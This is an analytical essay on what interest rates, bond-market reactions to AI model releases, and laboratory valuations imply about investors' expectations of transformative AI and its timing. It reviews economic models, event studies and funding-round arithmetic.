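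The evidence on death is less direct because nobody has measured how extinction risk has changed. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Evidence from the Cold War is closer to the case of AI, but it is conflicting. Chow and colleagues' post cites studies in which people who feared nuclear war saved less, while their paper cites an American survey in which they saved more. A nuclear war would also leave survivors who might badly need their savings.

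### From a probability to a yield

An AI timeline is a set of probabilities, so the useful question is how much a given chance of transformative AI should add to a bond's yield. Consider a bond that makes a single payment after T years, and suppose its yield would be r₀ if nobody expected transformative AI. Now suppose investors see a probability p that such AI will arrive before the bond matures and make the payment nearly worthless to its holder, who will be either dead or too rich to care. They will pay only (1 − p) times as much for the bond, and its yield becomes

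r₀ − ln(1 − p)/T.

The last part is the amount that AI adds, which the table shows in percentage points. It equals h in the earlier formula if the risk is the same every year.

| Chance of arrival before maturity | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 5.4 |

Long-term yields are surprisingly insensitive to expected AI timelines. If investors believed transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, that would add only 2.3 percentage points to the 30-year yield. The yield on a ten-year bond is a much better test of whether they expect it within a decade.

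"Nearly worthless" is a reasonable approximation if AI arrives well before the bond matures. After ten years of 30 per cent growth, a household would consume about 11 times as much as after ten years of 2 per cent growth, and with γ equal to 1 an extra dollar would be worth a eleventh as much to it. After only two years of such growth, the dollar would keep about 60 per cent of its value. If m is again the value of a dollar with transformative AI relative to its value without, the amount added to the yield is

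−ln[1 − p(1 − m)]/T.

With a probability of 50 per cent and m equal to 0.09, that is 2.0 points on a 30-year bond instead of 2.3.

### Comparing the sum with actual yields

The American 30-year real rate was 2.75 per cent on 31 March 2026. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range.

The probability implied by the 2.75 per cent rate depends on the baseline, meaning what the rate would be if nobody expected transformative AI. If the baseline is the 2022 average of 0.7 per cent, the rate is about two points higher, which would imply a 46 per cent chance of transformative AI within 30 years. If the baseline is the 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, the implied chance is 29 per cent. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses a model in which the baseline real rate is about 2.8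 per cent, so by that measure the rate in March 2026 implied no chance of transformative AI.

Maresca also used the model to estimate what rates would be if markets shared the beliefs of people who follow AI closely, taking one timeline from forecasters on Metaculus and another based on the estimates of the AI timelines researcher Ajeya Cotra. If growth rises to 30 per cent a year once transformative AI arrives, the 30-year real rate would be 5.7 per cent with the Metaculus timeline and 7.2 per cent with Cotra's. Actual rates are far below both. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) argues that real rates are also lower than they would be during a much smaller sustained boom, based on the period from the mid-1990s when growth in American output per hour rose from 1.7 per cent a year to 3.6 per cent for about eight years.

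Rates have nonetheless risen a good deal. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines why. It studies the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, and estimates it daily from inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS). The four models it uses strip out the extra return investors demand for holding long bonds. On average, the natural rate rose by 1.16 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. Changes within three-day windows around news about government deficits, such as votes in Congress and election results, added up to 0.23 points, a fifth of the total. News of AI models explained none of the rise, because rates tended to fall around major releases.

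Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Their method would miss beliefs about AI that spread gradually, through rumours and company earnings calls, so such beliefs could have contributed, but there are many other possible causes. The natural rate seems to have risen in many countries, which suggests a global cause. Asian exporters and oil producers may be holding fewer Western assets as trade and finance fragment. The inflation that followed the pandemic may have led investors to demand more compensation for inflation risk and to see government bonds as less safe. Countries also need capital to replace fossil fuels. Halperin names monetary policy and the fight against inflation as probable causes.

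AI may also be raising rates through investment demand, even if no one expects explosive growth. Halperin points to Meta's recent bond of about $27 billion and thinks borrowing to build data centres is probably pushing up rates already. A company will borrow for a data centre if it expects a decent return over the next few years. Of the four dates, this effect depends on when revenue arrives, whereas the saving argument depends on when households become rich or die.

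With this many causes, it is easy to misjudge r₀ by one point, which can change the implied probability for a 30-year bond by as much as 26 percentage points. Comparing maturities helps a little. Impatience affects all maturities about equally, while AI that investors expected mainly in the 2030s and 2040s would raise the 30-year rate more than the ten-year rate. At the end of 2022 both were 1.6 per cent, so investors were accepting roughly the same rate for the two decades after 2032 as for the decade before. A higher rate in some of the later years might have suggested when investors expected AI, but there wasn't one. However, long bonds usually carry extra compensation for risk, which can change over time.

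Very short-term rates are no use for inferring AI timelines, because someone lending for a year need only consider whether AI will make them rich or kill them within that year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) nevertheless cites a one-year real rate of 1.2 per cent as "utterly at odds" with AGI being developed within 20 years. In Maresca's model, even Cotra's timeline leaves the one-year rate at 3.1 per cent, barely above its level without AI, though it more than doubles the 30-year rate.

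The conclusion about short timelines is more robust. If the ten-year real rate at the end of 2022 would have been at least minus 1 per cent without AI, about as low as it had been that March, then AI was adding at most 2.6 points, and investors could have put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at no more than 23 per cent. Chow and colleagues said that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of 0 to 10 years. On their assumptions about the value of money after AI, that seems fair, at least as a rejection of the view that such AI was more likely than not.

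### Who would trade on doom or abundance?

The argument about saving doesn't depend on bets that pay only when money is useless, so the common objection that nobody can profit from such bets doesn't apply. Someone who owns 30-year bonds and sees a 50 per cent chance that they will be worthless can sell them at today's price and benefit by spending the proceeds now. If enough investors do the same, bond prices fall and yields rise while money is still useful.

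People who take extinction seriously may still save in case they survive. The formula accounts for this, because a 50 per cent chance of extinction halves the value of a future payment but doesn't eliminate it.

A more serious problem is that many people have to share the belief before it moves interest rates much. A small group can sell all its bonds with little effect on the price, because other investors will buy them. To have any further effect, its members would have to borrow. At a real rate of 2.75 per cent, someone who borrows $1 and repays everything after 30 years owes about $2.26 in today's money, which is a bargain if there is a good chance that the debt will never matter. But few lenders offer such terms to individuals. They want collateral and payments from the first year. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to cover payments they have promised, and even if they came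 to share the belief, they would need to keep buying unless those obligations changed.

The remaining option is to bet on the rise in interest rates that the fund manager Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 26 per cent, and anyone who has sold it short profits. Chow and colleagues estimate that if markets are wrong about AI, traders could make about $1 trillion in the Treasury market alone. But to make any of this money, a trader has to cover the cost of the position until other investors change their minds. That might work if AI progresses visibly over several years. If a laboratory makes a sudden breakthrough in secret and the world changes within months, the trader may earn nothing useful despite being right.

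The objection therefore doesn't rule out inferring timelines from interest rates, but it limits whose timelines we can infer. A rate near 3 per cent is compatible with a wealthy minority being nearly certain that transformative AI will arrive in the 2030s. It would be hard to explain if most of the money in the bond market belonged to people who were nearly certain of this and expected it to either make them rich or kill them.

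### Would a dollar really be worth less?

The argument assumes that people get less satisfaction from an extra dollar as they become richer. Nicholas Decker questions this in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution. Growth lets people buy more of the same things, but it also lets them buy things that weren't available before. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI improves future goods so much that a dollar spent in 2045 brings more satisfaction than one spent now, people should save more, and falling interest rates might be a sign that AGI is coming.

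Chow and colleagues accept that this is possible. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high even when consumption grows without limit. Expected abundance would then not affect the real rate, although expected extinction would still raise it. The same is true if people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else, because growth that makes everyone richer gives nobody a reason to save less.

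If γ is 1 and consumption rises tenfold, new goods would have to make an extra dollar ten times as useful to cancel the effect on interest rates. Without new goods, the extra dollar would be worth a tenth as much after the rise, and a 20 per cent chance of that rise would add about 0.66 percentage points to a 30-year yield. If new goods doubled the value of a dollar at every level of consumption, the same chance would still add 0.58 points.

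A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that new goods have so far slowed the rate at which extra consumption loses value, without reversing it, and that most investors expecting an AI boom would probably expect the same. Longer life may be an exception. If AI made it possible to buy another fifty healthy years, people might well want to save as much as they could beforehand, though how much they would save would depend on the price, which is unknown. The commenter concludes, I think rightly, that low rates remain evidence against widespread expectations of AGI, but weaker evidence than they would be if people could only ever buy more of what they already have.

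### What if bondholders don't share in the gains?

Unequal ownership of AI is a bigger problem for the argument. The basic formula treats the economy as a single household that gets richer when the economy grows. Many households live on wages and own few or no shares. If they expect AI to take their jobs and enrich someone else, they have good reason to save and to keep their savings in safe assets.

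In Maresca's 2026 model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, transformative AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the safe rate miss out on the capital gains or see their labour lose value. These savers' consumption can fall even as total consumption rises sharply.

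For these households m is greater than 1. With Chen's value of 3.2, a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI would lower a 30-year yield by about 1.2 percentage points, whereas the simple calculation has it rising by 0.74. An observer who didn't know which kind of household set the price of bonds could get both the sign and the size of the effect wrong.

Chow and colleagues anticipated the problem in their post and gave two replies. The first was that asset prices roughly reflect the average investor weighted by wealth, so if an elite expected to become extremely rich, its wish to spend early would dominate. The second was that growth of 30 per cent a year would be impossible without benefits for the whole economy. The first reply is in tension with their later paper. That paper discusses models in which people can't borrow freely or insure themselves against losing income, and in those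 models the interest rate depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. After an AI boom, that could easily be a worker worried about losing income. The paper still finds that growth raises rates, but its benchmark case assumes that the risks to individual incomes don't vary with total output, and AI might well break that assumption.

The second reply is better, although benefits for the whole economy might not reach everyone, and people who expect them to might still worry about the years in between. It would also be odd for safe loans to cost almost nothing while shares earn over 20 per cent more. Shareholders would want to borrow as much as they could to buy more shares, which should push the safe rate back up. Something has to restrain this borrowing, such as the risk of the shares or limits on credit, and the stronger the restraint, the further rates would fall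 in practice.

Andrews and Farboodi describe two more ways that good news about AI could lower Treasury yields, even if no one is pessimistic about growth. If the gains go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, the supply of savings grows and interest rates fall. And if faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, lenders may see less risk in American government debt.

### Competing for a share of AI's income

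Unequal ownership can also raise interest rates. In Maresca's earlier model, transformative AI replaces all human labour as soon as it arrives, and the income from that labour goes to households according to how much capital they own at the time. In the main version, a household with 10 per cent more capital gets 10 per cent more of this income. Households therefore save hard to get ahead of each other, but because they all do so, none of them gains an advantage and they all consume less than they would like.

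In this model, a household that buys capital, such as a factory, also acquires a claim on the future income of AI, while one that buys a bond does not. Bonds therefore have to pay more, even though more saving would normally lower interest rates. Competition for claims on AI's income raises the one-year real rate from about 3 per cent to 9.9 per cent with Cotra's timeline and 16.3 per cent with Metaculus's. The 30-year rate rises to a little over 12 per cent with either timeline, compared with 7.2 and 5.7 per cent respectively from growth alone. Growth after AI's arrival is 30 per cent a year in every version, so the difference comes entirely from this competition.

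These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, as Maresca recognises. Households in the model begin by saving about 80 per cent of the economy's output. The result also depends on the assumption that bonds don't count as wealth when AI's income is shared out. If a government or a market gave the same share to someone with $1 million in Treasury bonds as to someone with $1 million in factories, bonds would need no extra return. Heavy saving would then push down the returns on both. It isn't obvious that owning a warehouse in 2035 would entitle anyone to more of AI's income than owning a bond they could sell to buy shares in an AI company.

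In both of Maresca's models, people worry that AI will move income from workers to owners, but the models predict opposite effects on interest rates. The effect depends on whether people respond by looking for safety or by trying to become owners themselves, and the level of a bond yield doesn't show which they are doing.

### What a low or rising rate shows

A low long-term real interest rate suggests that the investors who set bond prices don't believe both that transformative AI is likely before the bond matures and that it will make their money much less valuable. They might reject either belief. Halperin calls the test a "simple gut check" that can rule out confident expectations of growth above 10 per cent over a short horizon, but says that growth of 5 per cent would be astounding and still hard to detect in interest rates.

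Investors also trade on their own theories, which may differ from Chow and colleagues'. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI may lower real rates in the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth, because people will save more as a precaution and expect the government's finances to improve. If PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, acts on that view, it will buy long-term bonds when it becomes more optimistic about AI, pushing yields down. American central bankers disagree as well. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while Fed chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

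An invented example shows how strongly a low rate might count as evidence. Suppose an observer sees a 30 per cent chance that bond investors, taken together, consider transformative AI more likely than not within 30 years. If they do, the observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the 30-year real rate would still be below 3 per cent, perhaps because ownership is as unequal as in Maresca's 2026 model. If they don't, the chance is 80 per cent. Seeing a rate below 3 per cent should then lower the observer's probability that investors hold this view from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. This change is meaningful, but much smaller than the gap between a 3 per cent rate and the basic formula's 31 per cent might suggest.

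The rise since 2022 is weaker evidence in the other direction. An increase of one or two points could easily have happened without AI, and the studies so far give no good reason to attribute it to expectations of explosive growth. A ten-year real rate of 8 per cent, without a debt crisis or a central bank fighting inflation, would be stronger evidence of such expectations.

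## Do bond prices move when stronger AI models are released?

It is hard to learn much about AI from the level of a long-term interest rate without knowing what the rate would be if nobody expected AI to matter. A sudden change in the rate is easier to interpret because impatience, demographics and government debt barely change within a week. If bond yields jump in a week when a laboratory releases a much better model, those factors can't explain the jump. Economists call this approach an event study and often use it to measure how markets respond to central banks.

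An event study of AI works only if investors learn something new on the chosen dates. A model that performs exactly as investors expected should not move bond prices, however capable it is. Other news that matters to bondholders must also not tend to come out on the same dates. The window around each date has to be long enough to include leaks and slow reactions, but a longer window also includes more unrelated news.

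Bond yields move a lot on unrelated news. Figures in Christensen and Rudebusch's paper on the natural rate imply that the ten-year Treasury yield has typically moved by about 6 basis points a day since 2020 (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Over 30 trading days, random moves of that size add up to about 33 basis points, up or down. Averaging across 30 separate releases would cut this noise to about 6 basis points with 30-day windows, or about 8.5 with 60-day windows. An effect of 10 basis points is therefore close to the smallest such a study can detect.

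### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its flagship model. These four laboratories had models near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, more consistently than any others. The main window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after it, about six weeks each way, and a shorter window runs from 15 days before to 15 after.

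On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a model's release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Early access for a few testers may be part of the reason, but it doesn't obviously explain why bond traders would react two or three weeks ahead. METR, which evaluates AI models, received GPT-4.5 only a week before the public did.

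The windows overlap heavily. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025, and every trading day of that year falls within 30 trading days of at least one of them, so the year has no days outside the windows to use for comparison. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression that treats each day's change in yields as a sum of effects, such as the effect of being three days after one release plus that of being twelve days before another. This works only if every release has the same effect at a given number of days before or after it.

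To check whether the fall could be due to chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured how yields moved around those dates. This test assumes that laboratories might as well have picked their release dates at random within each year. Another test keeps the real dates but shifts the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It still works if one laboratory's release hastens another's, but it assumes that yields behaved in much the same way throughout the period, and it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

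### Good news and bad news

Because a release can also disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer or further away. For 17 releases the date moved closer, which they count as good news about the pace of progress, and for 13 it moved further away. They also used a rank correlation to test whether yields fell more when the date moved closer by a larger amount.

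Each p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if releases had nothing to do with yields. All are corrected for testing many different bonds.

| Test | 15 days each way | 30 days each way |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
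| Bad news, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news, shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank correlation with the forecast | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence for a fall over the shorter window is fairly strong, especially around good news, but the evidence that it lasts for six weeks is much weaker. For 20-year Treasury yields, the correlation with the forecast drops from 0.59 in the shorter window to 0.17 in the longer one.

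Yields fell on good news but, oddly, didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been very bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the others. But that probability was already above 95 per cent by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so the evidence for this explanation comes almost entirely from the earliest releases.

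The main result holds up under several checks. Leaving out any single release date makes little difference, including 14 March 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released models four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant, but doesn't change its direction. Yields on long bonds also fell significantly around good news after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. The same was true when they drew the comparison dates from central bank meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

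Christensen and Rudebusch are wary of such long windows because investors have a strong incentive to react quickly. They used three-day windows for releases up to September 2025. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 1.3 basis points a day inside the windows, or about 4 basis points per release, and rose by 0.2 a day outside them. The result is only marginally significant, but it's harder to attribute to unrelated news than a result from longer windows.

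### How the result has changed

The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024, including releases by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The median change over the 15 trading days on either side of a release exceeded 10 basis points for most bonds and was clearest for those with 20 or 30 years to maturity. The newer version uses twice as many dates, and its estimate of the change in beliefs from each release is about half as large.

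Sorting releases into good and bad news is also new. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi checked only whether forecasts tended to move around releases. The expected date of "weak" AGI, which has easier criteria, moved closer, but the expected date for the harder question, which they now use to sort releases, showed no clear change. Because they introduced the split after seeing much of the data, its results are somewhat weaker evidence than those of a test planned in advance.

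Another result from 2025 fits poorly with the idea that investors learned a lot from these releases. Yields moved in an unusual direction around them, but not by unusually large amounts. Andrews and Farboodi had expected large moves in no consistent direction, since important news should sometimes push yields up and sometimes down.

Their interpretation has also become more cautious. In an October newspaper column, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) concluded that investors took AI's economic potential seriously but seemed unconvinced that it would bring sustained or widespread growth. The 2026 paper presents this as one of several possibilities and states that its data cannot show which is correct.

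### Turning the fall into beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi translate the fall into beliefs using forward rates, the rates that bond prices imply today for lending that starts in the future. They look at inflation-protected lending that starts in ten years' time and lasts for n years. In a simplified model, the forward rate is approximately

f = constant + δ + γμ − ½γ²nσ².

Here δ is the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, and μ is the growth that investors expect from AI. As in the previous section's interest-rate formula, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Uncertainty about AI's effect on growth, σ², compounds over time, so an increase in it would lower the rate more for longer loans. The other two terms shift the rate equally for every n.

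Forward rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points around releases, relative to other dates. The fall was nearly the same for every n, so greater uncertainty explains it poorly in this model. If the whole fall came from δ, the average release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. If it all came from μ, and γ is 2, the average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points.

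These figures depend on strong assumptions. The model treats the economy as one household that can insure against every risk, and it assumes that AI's lasting effect on growth starts only after ten years. It also assumes that an extreme outcome is no more likely when AI does more for growth, which Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge is doubtful.

The totals are hard to believe. Across 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of a normal 2 per cent growth rate. Alternatively, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would then have needed to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.93 per cent, or about 26 per cent per decade, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Beliefs could have moved back between releases, but then the changes around releases would be a poor guide to how beliefs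 changed overall.

Andrews and Farboodi can also rule out extreme outcomes as the whole explanation. The chance of extinction or unlimited abundance shouldn't affect the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date, such as an ordinary and an inflation-protected Treasury. But at long maturities, ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to protected ones, probably because investors expected less inflation.

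### Safer debt or richer savers

Yields could also fall because investors became more optimistic about growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes American government debt safer, because tax revenue responds to growth far more than spending does. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

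In their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth raises the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 per cent, and would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in. The ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over a fifteen-day window around each of 17 model releases. By the same ratio, the average release raised expected annual growth by about 0.013 percentage points. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, however, a similar fall in yields implies lower expected growth.

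The calculation allows for the higher real interest rates that faster growth would bring. Without those higher rates, the gain in value would be $2.5 trillion. But the result depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, and Kung, Lustig and Paron note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Richer savers are another possible cause of falling yields. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a large share of it, and their growing wealth gradually lowers interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi point out that yields could then fall even if investors expected consumption to rise broadly. In Maresca's model, by contrast, yields fall because the people who hold safe bonds miss out on AI's gains.

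These explanations make different predictions about other prices.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | What happened around releases |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unlimited abundance less likely | Ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries gain equally | Ordinary ones gained more at long maturities |
| Lower expected growth | Expected company profits fall too | No clear change in the S&P 500 |
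| Safer government debt | Treasuries gain more than corporate bonds, and insurance against a government default gets cheaper | Neither clearly happened |
| Richer savers | Share prices rise as safe yields fall | No clear change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia |

None of them does well, though the tests are weak. The default insurance covers only five years, and AI news may change the riskiness of companies as well as the government's. Share prices are also noisy, and they depend on interest rates as well as profits. Still, the lack of a clear reaction in Nvidia's shares is a problem for the whole exercise. Nvidia sells chips to several of these laboratories, so its shares should have been among the first to move if the releases brought important news about AI progress.

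Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates help a little in judging the fiscal explanation. Within their three-day windows, the inflation-protected rate for lending between five and ten years ahead fell by about 63 basis points in total, while their four estimates of the natural rate fell by 23 to 35 basis points. Kung, Lustig and Paron's fiscal explanation works through the extra return that investors demand for holding Treasuries, not through the natural rate, so it might account for the part of the fall that the natural rate doesn't explain, but probably not for the whole fall.

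### Open and closed models

The models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are almost all closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that runs them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones over the 15 trading days before and after each release. The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

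The gap between the two groups is more reliable than the rise around open releases, which was indistinguishable from the general trend in some tests. Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but neither fact explained the gap. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away. This conflicts with the good-news pattern, although the samples and methods differ. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less significant.

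If the gap is real, it counts against any explanation in which yields depend only on how fast AI is advancing. The fiscal explanation would work only if open models raised tax revenue much less than closed models do, or even reduced it. An explanation based on who benefits fits the gap better. Closed models may concentrate profits among wealthy shareholders, who save them, while open models may spread the gains and give many more companies a reason to borrow and invest. Björkegren mentions both possibilities but doesn't claim to have tested either.

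AI could be raising yields overall through corporate borrowing, even if yields fall around model releases. Bond investors quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) share Halperin's view that heavy corporate borrowing is pushing yields up. An event study could miss this effect because it measures only the changes inside its windows, while companies borrow throughout the year.

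### Belief in transformative AI, and when

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility of transformative AI, which they define as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards. Their results do suggest that bond traders treat some AI releases as news about the whole economy, not just about technology companies. But traders could react this way without expecting transformative AI. On Kung, Lustig and Paron's account, the 17 releases they study need only have raised expected growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year together, which would hardly be transformative. If richer savers are the cause, investors need only expect AI to make shareholders considerably wealthier.

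The study doesn't show when bond investors expect transformative AI to arrive. Even if every release persuaded them that it would arrive sooner, the 30-year yield might not change. Suppose they raise the chance of transformative AI within 20 years from 10 to 15 per cent but still put the chance within 30 years at 25 per cent. By the simple saving argument, the 20-year yield would rise by about 0.29 percentage points and the 30-year yield wouldn't change. To detect a change in the expected date, one would need to see some maturities move differently from others in this way. Around the actual releases, yields fell at nearly all maturities, and forward rates beyond ten years fell by similar amounts. The only arrival dates in the study are Metaculus forecasts, which Andrews and Farboodi use to sort the releases, not to measure investors' expectations.

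## What do venture funding and company valuations imply about timing?

Investors who expect AGI to make its owners rich can buy part of a company trying to build it. For OpenAI, that means taking part in a funding round, in which a private company sells new shares to venture capital funds, suppliers and other large investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Shares in these companies are a far more direct bet on AI than a Treasury bond, but they have no maturity date, so observers have to infer timing from the price alone.

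### How a funding round sets a valuation

According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), investors agreed in February to put $110 billion into the company at a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, its value before the new cash. Adding the cash gives a post-money valuation of $840 billion, of which the new investors own 110/840, or 13 per cent. The valuation is calculated by multiplying the price of a new share by the number of shares, as if every share carried the same rights. Investors can therefore agree to it without believing that the other 87 per cent would sell at the same price.

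A start-up's headline valuation is often higher than what its investors expect the company to be worth. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares. If the company is sold or wound up, these let them take back what they paid before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the company does well, they can convert them to ordinary shares. Suppose investors pay $100 million for a tenth of a start-up, which gives it a headline valuation of $1 billion. They see a 10 per cent chance that it will be worth $4 billion, a 60 per cent chance that a larger company will buy it for $150 million, and a 30 per cent chance that it will fail completely. Ignoring delay, their preferred shares are worth the $100 million they paid, with $40 million coming from the first outcome and $60 million from the second. But the expected value of the whole company is only $490 million, less than half the headline valuation.

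Preferred shares normally become ordinary ones when a company goes public, so this problem mostly affects private companies. How much it inflates a private valuation depends on the shares' terms and the chance of a sale at a low price.

Some investors also get part of their money back as sales. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) describes technology companies that invest billions in AI start-ups, which immediately spend the money on the investors' cloud services. OpenAI's $110 billion included $50 billion from Amazon (part of it conditional) and $30 billion from Nvidia, both of which supply OpenAI with computing. If a chip maker keeps half of its revenue as gross profit, and OpenAI spends a $30 billion investment from it on chips that it couldn't otherwise have sold, the investment has a net cost of $15 billion, so the chip maker breaks even if its shares in OpenAI are worth half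 of the $30 billion. If chips are scarce and another customer would have paid just as much, the investment costs the full $30 billion.

Anthropic's public offering provides a rough check on such deals. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought about $26 billion of shares at $83 each, the same price public investors paid. Most public investors have nothing to sell to Anthropic, so in this case the suppliers probably didn't pay much more than outsiders would have.

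### Working backwards from a price

Suppose success would make a laboratory worth X after T years, failure would leave it worthless, and investors require an expected return of r a year. If they pay a price that values the company at V, the chance of success that just justifies the price is

p = V × (1 + r)^T / X.

With an assumed payoff of $10 trillion and a required return of 15 per cent a year, OpenAI's $730 billion valuation implies an 11 per cent chance of success if success would come in three years, 30 per cent if in ten and 59 per cent if in fifteen. The same valuation is therefore consistent with either a small chance of AGI in 2029 or a better-than-even chance of AGI in 2041.

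The price rules out some combinations of probability, payoff and timing. Even if investors were certain of a success worth $10 trillion, they would need it within about 19 years, because $730 billion invested at 15 per cent a year would grow to the same amount in that time. If they expected success to be worth $30 trillion, they could wait almost 27 years.

The implied chance of success also depends heavily on the return investors require. With a ten-year wait, it is 16 per cent if they require 8 per cent a year, and 68 per cent if they require 25. Venture funds often quote targets of 25 per cent or more, but these are usually the returns they seek from investments that succeed, set high enough to make up for those that fail. Using them here would count the risk of failure twice. OpenAI will probably also sell more shares before it succeeds. If that reduces existing holders' stake by 30 per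 cent, the implied chance with a ten-year wait and a 15 per cent required return rises from 30 to 42 per cent.

The assumption that failure leaves OpenAI worthless is plainly wrong, because it has a large business that would survive without AGI. If that business is worth B, the formula becomes

p = (V − B) × (1 + r)^T / X,

where X is now the extra value that AGI would add. The table uses a price of $730 billion and a required return of 15 per cent.

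| Value of ordinary business | Extra value from AGI | Success in 3 years | In 10 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 trillion | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| $400 billion | $10 trillion | 5% | 13% | 27% |
| Nothing | $30 trillion | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| $400 billion | $30 trillion | 2% | 4% | 9% |

Changes in valuation are just as ambiguous. OpenAI's latest round values it at $1.25 trillion. If investors initially assumed a 30 per cent chance of success in ten years and gave the ordinary business no value, the $520 billion increase could mean that they now put the chance at 51 per cent. It could also mean that they expect success almost four years sooner, or that the ordinary business accounts for the whole increase and their beliefs about AGI haven't changed.

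### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Investors in a laboratory with no products must be paying mostly for the hope of AGI. Safe Superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever, promises that its first and only product will be superintelligence. The 2025 forum post *Finance and AI Timelines* compared Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation with Anthropic's $61.5 billion and OpenAI's $260 billion. The post's simple theory was that all three had a similar chance of building AGI, and that investors paid more for OpenAI because it might become the next Alphabet or Meta.

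Taken literally, this means that at most $32 billion of each company's valuation came from the hope of AGI. Ordinary business would then explain at least 88 per cent of OpenAI's valuation and 48 per cent of Anthropic's. If AGI would be worth $10 trillion in ten years, $32 billion implies a 1.3 per cent chance of success. The post suggests that AGI would be worth tens or hundreds of trillions, which makes the implied chance even smaller. It concludes that Wall Street expected AI to be about as transformative as the search engine.

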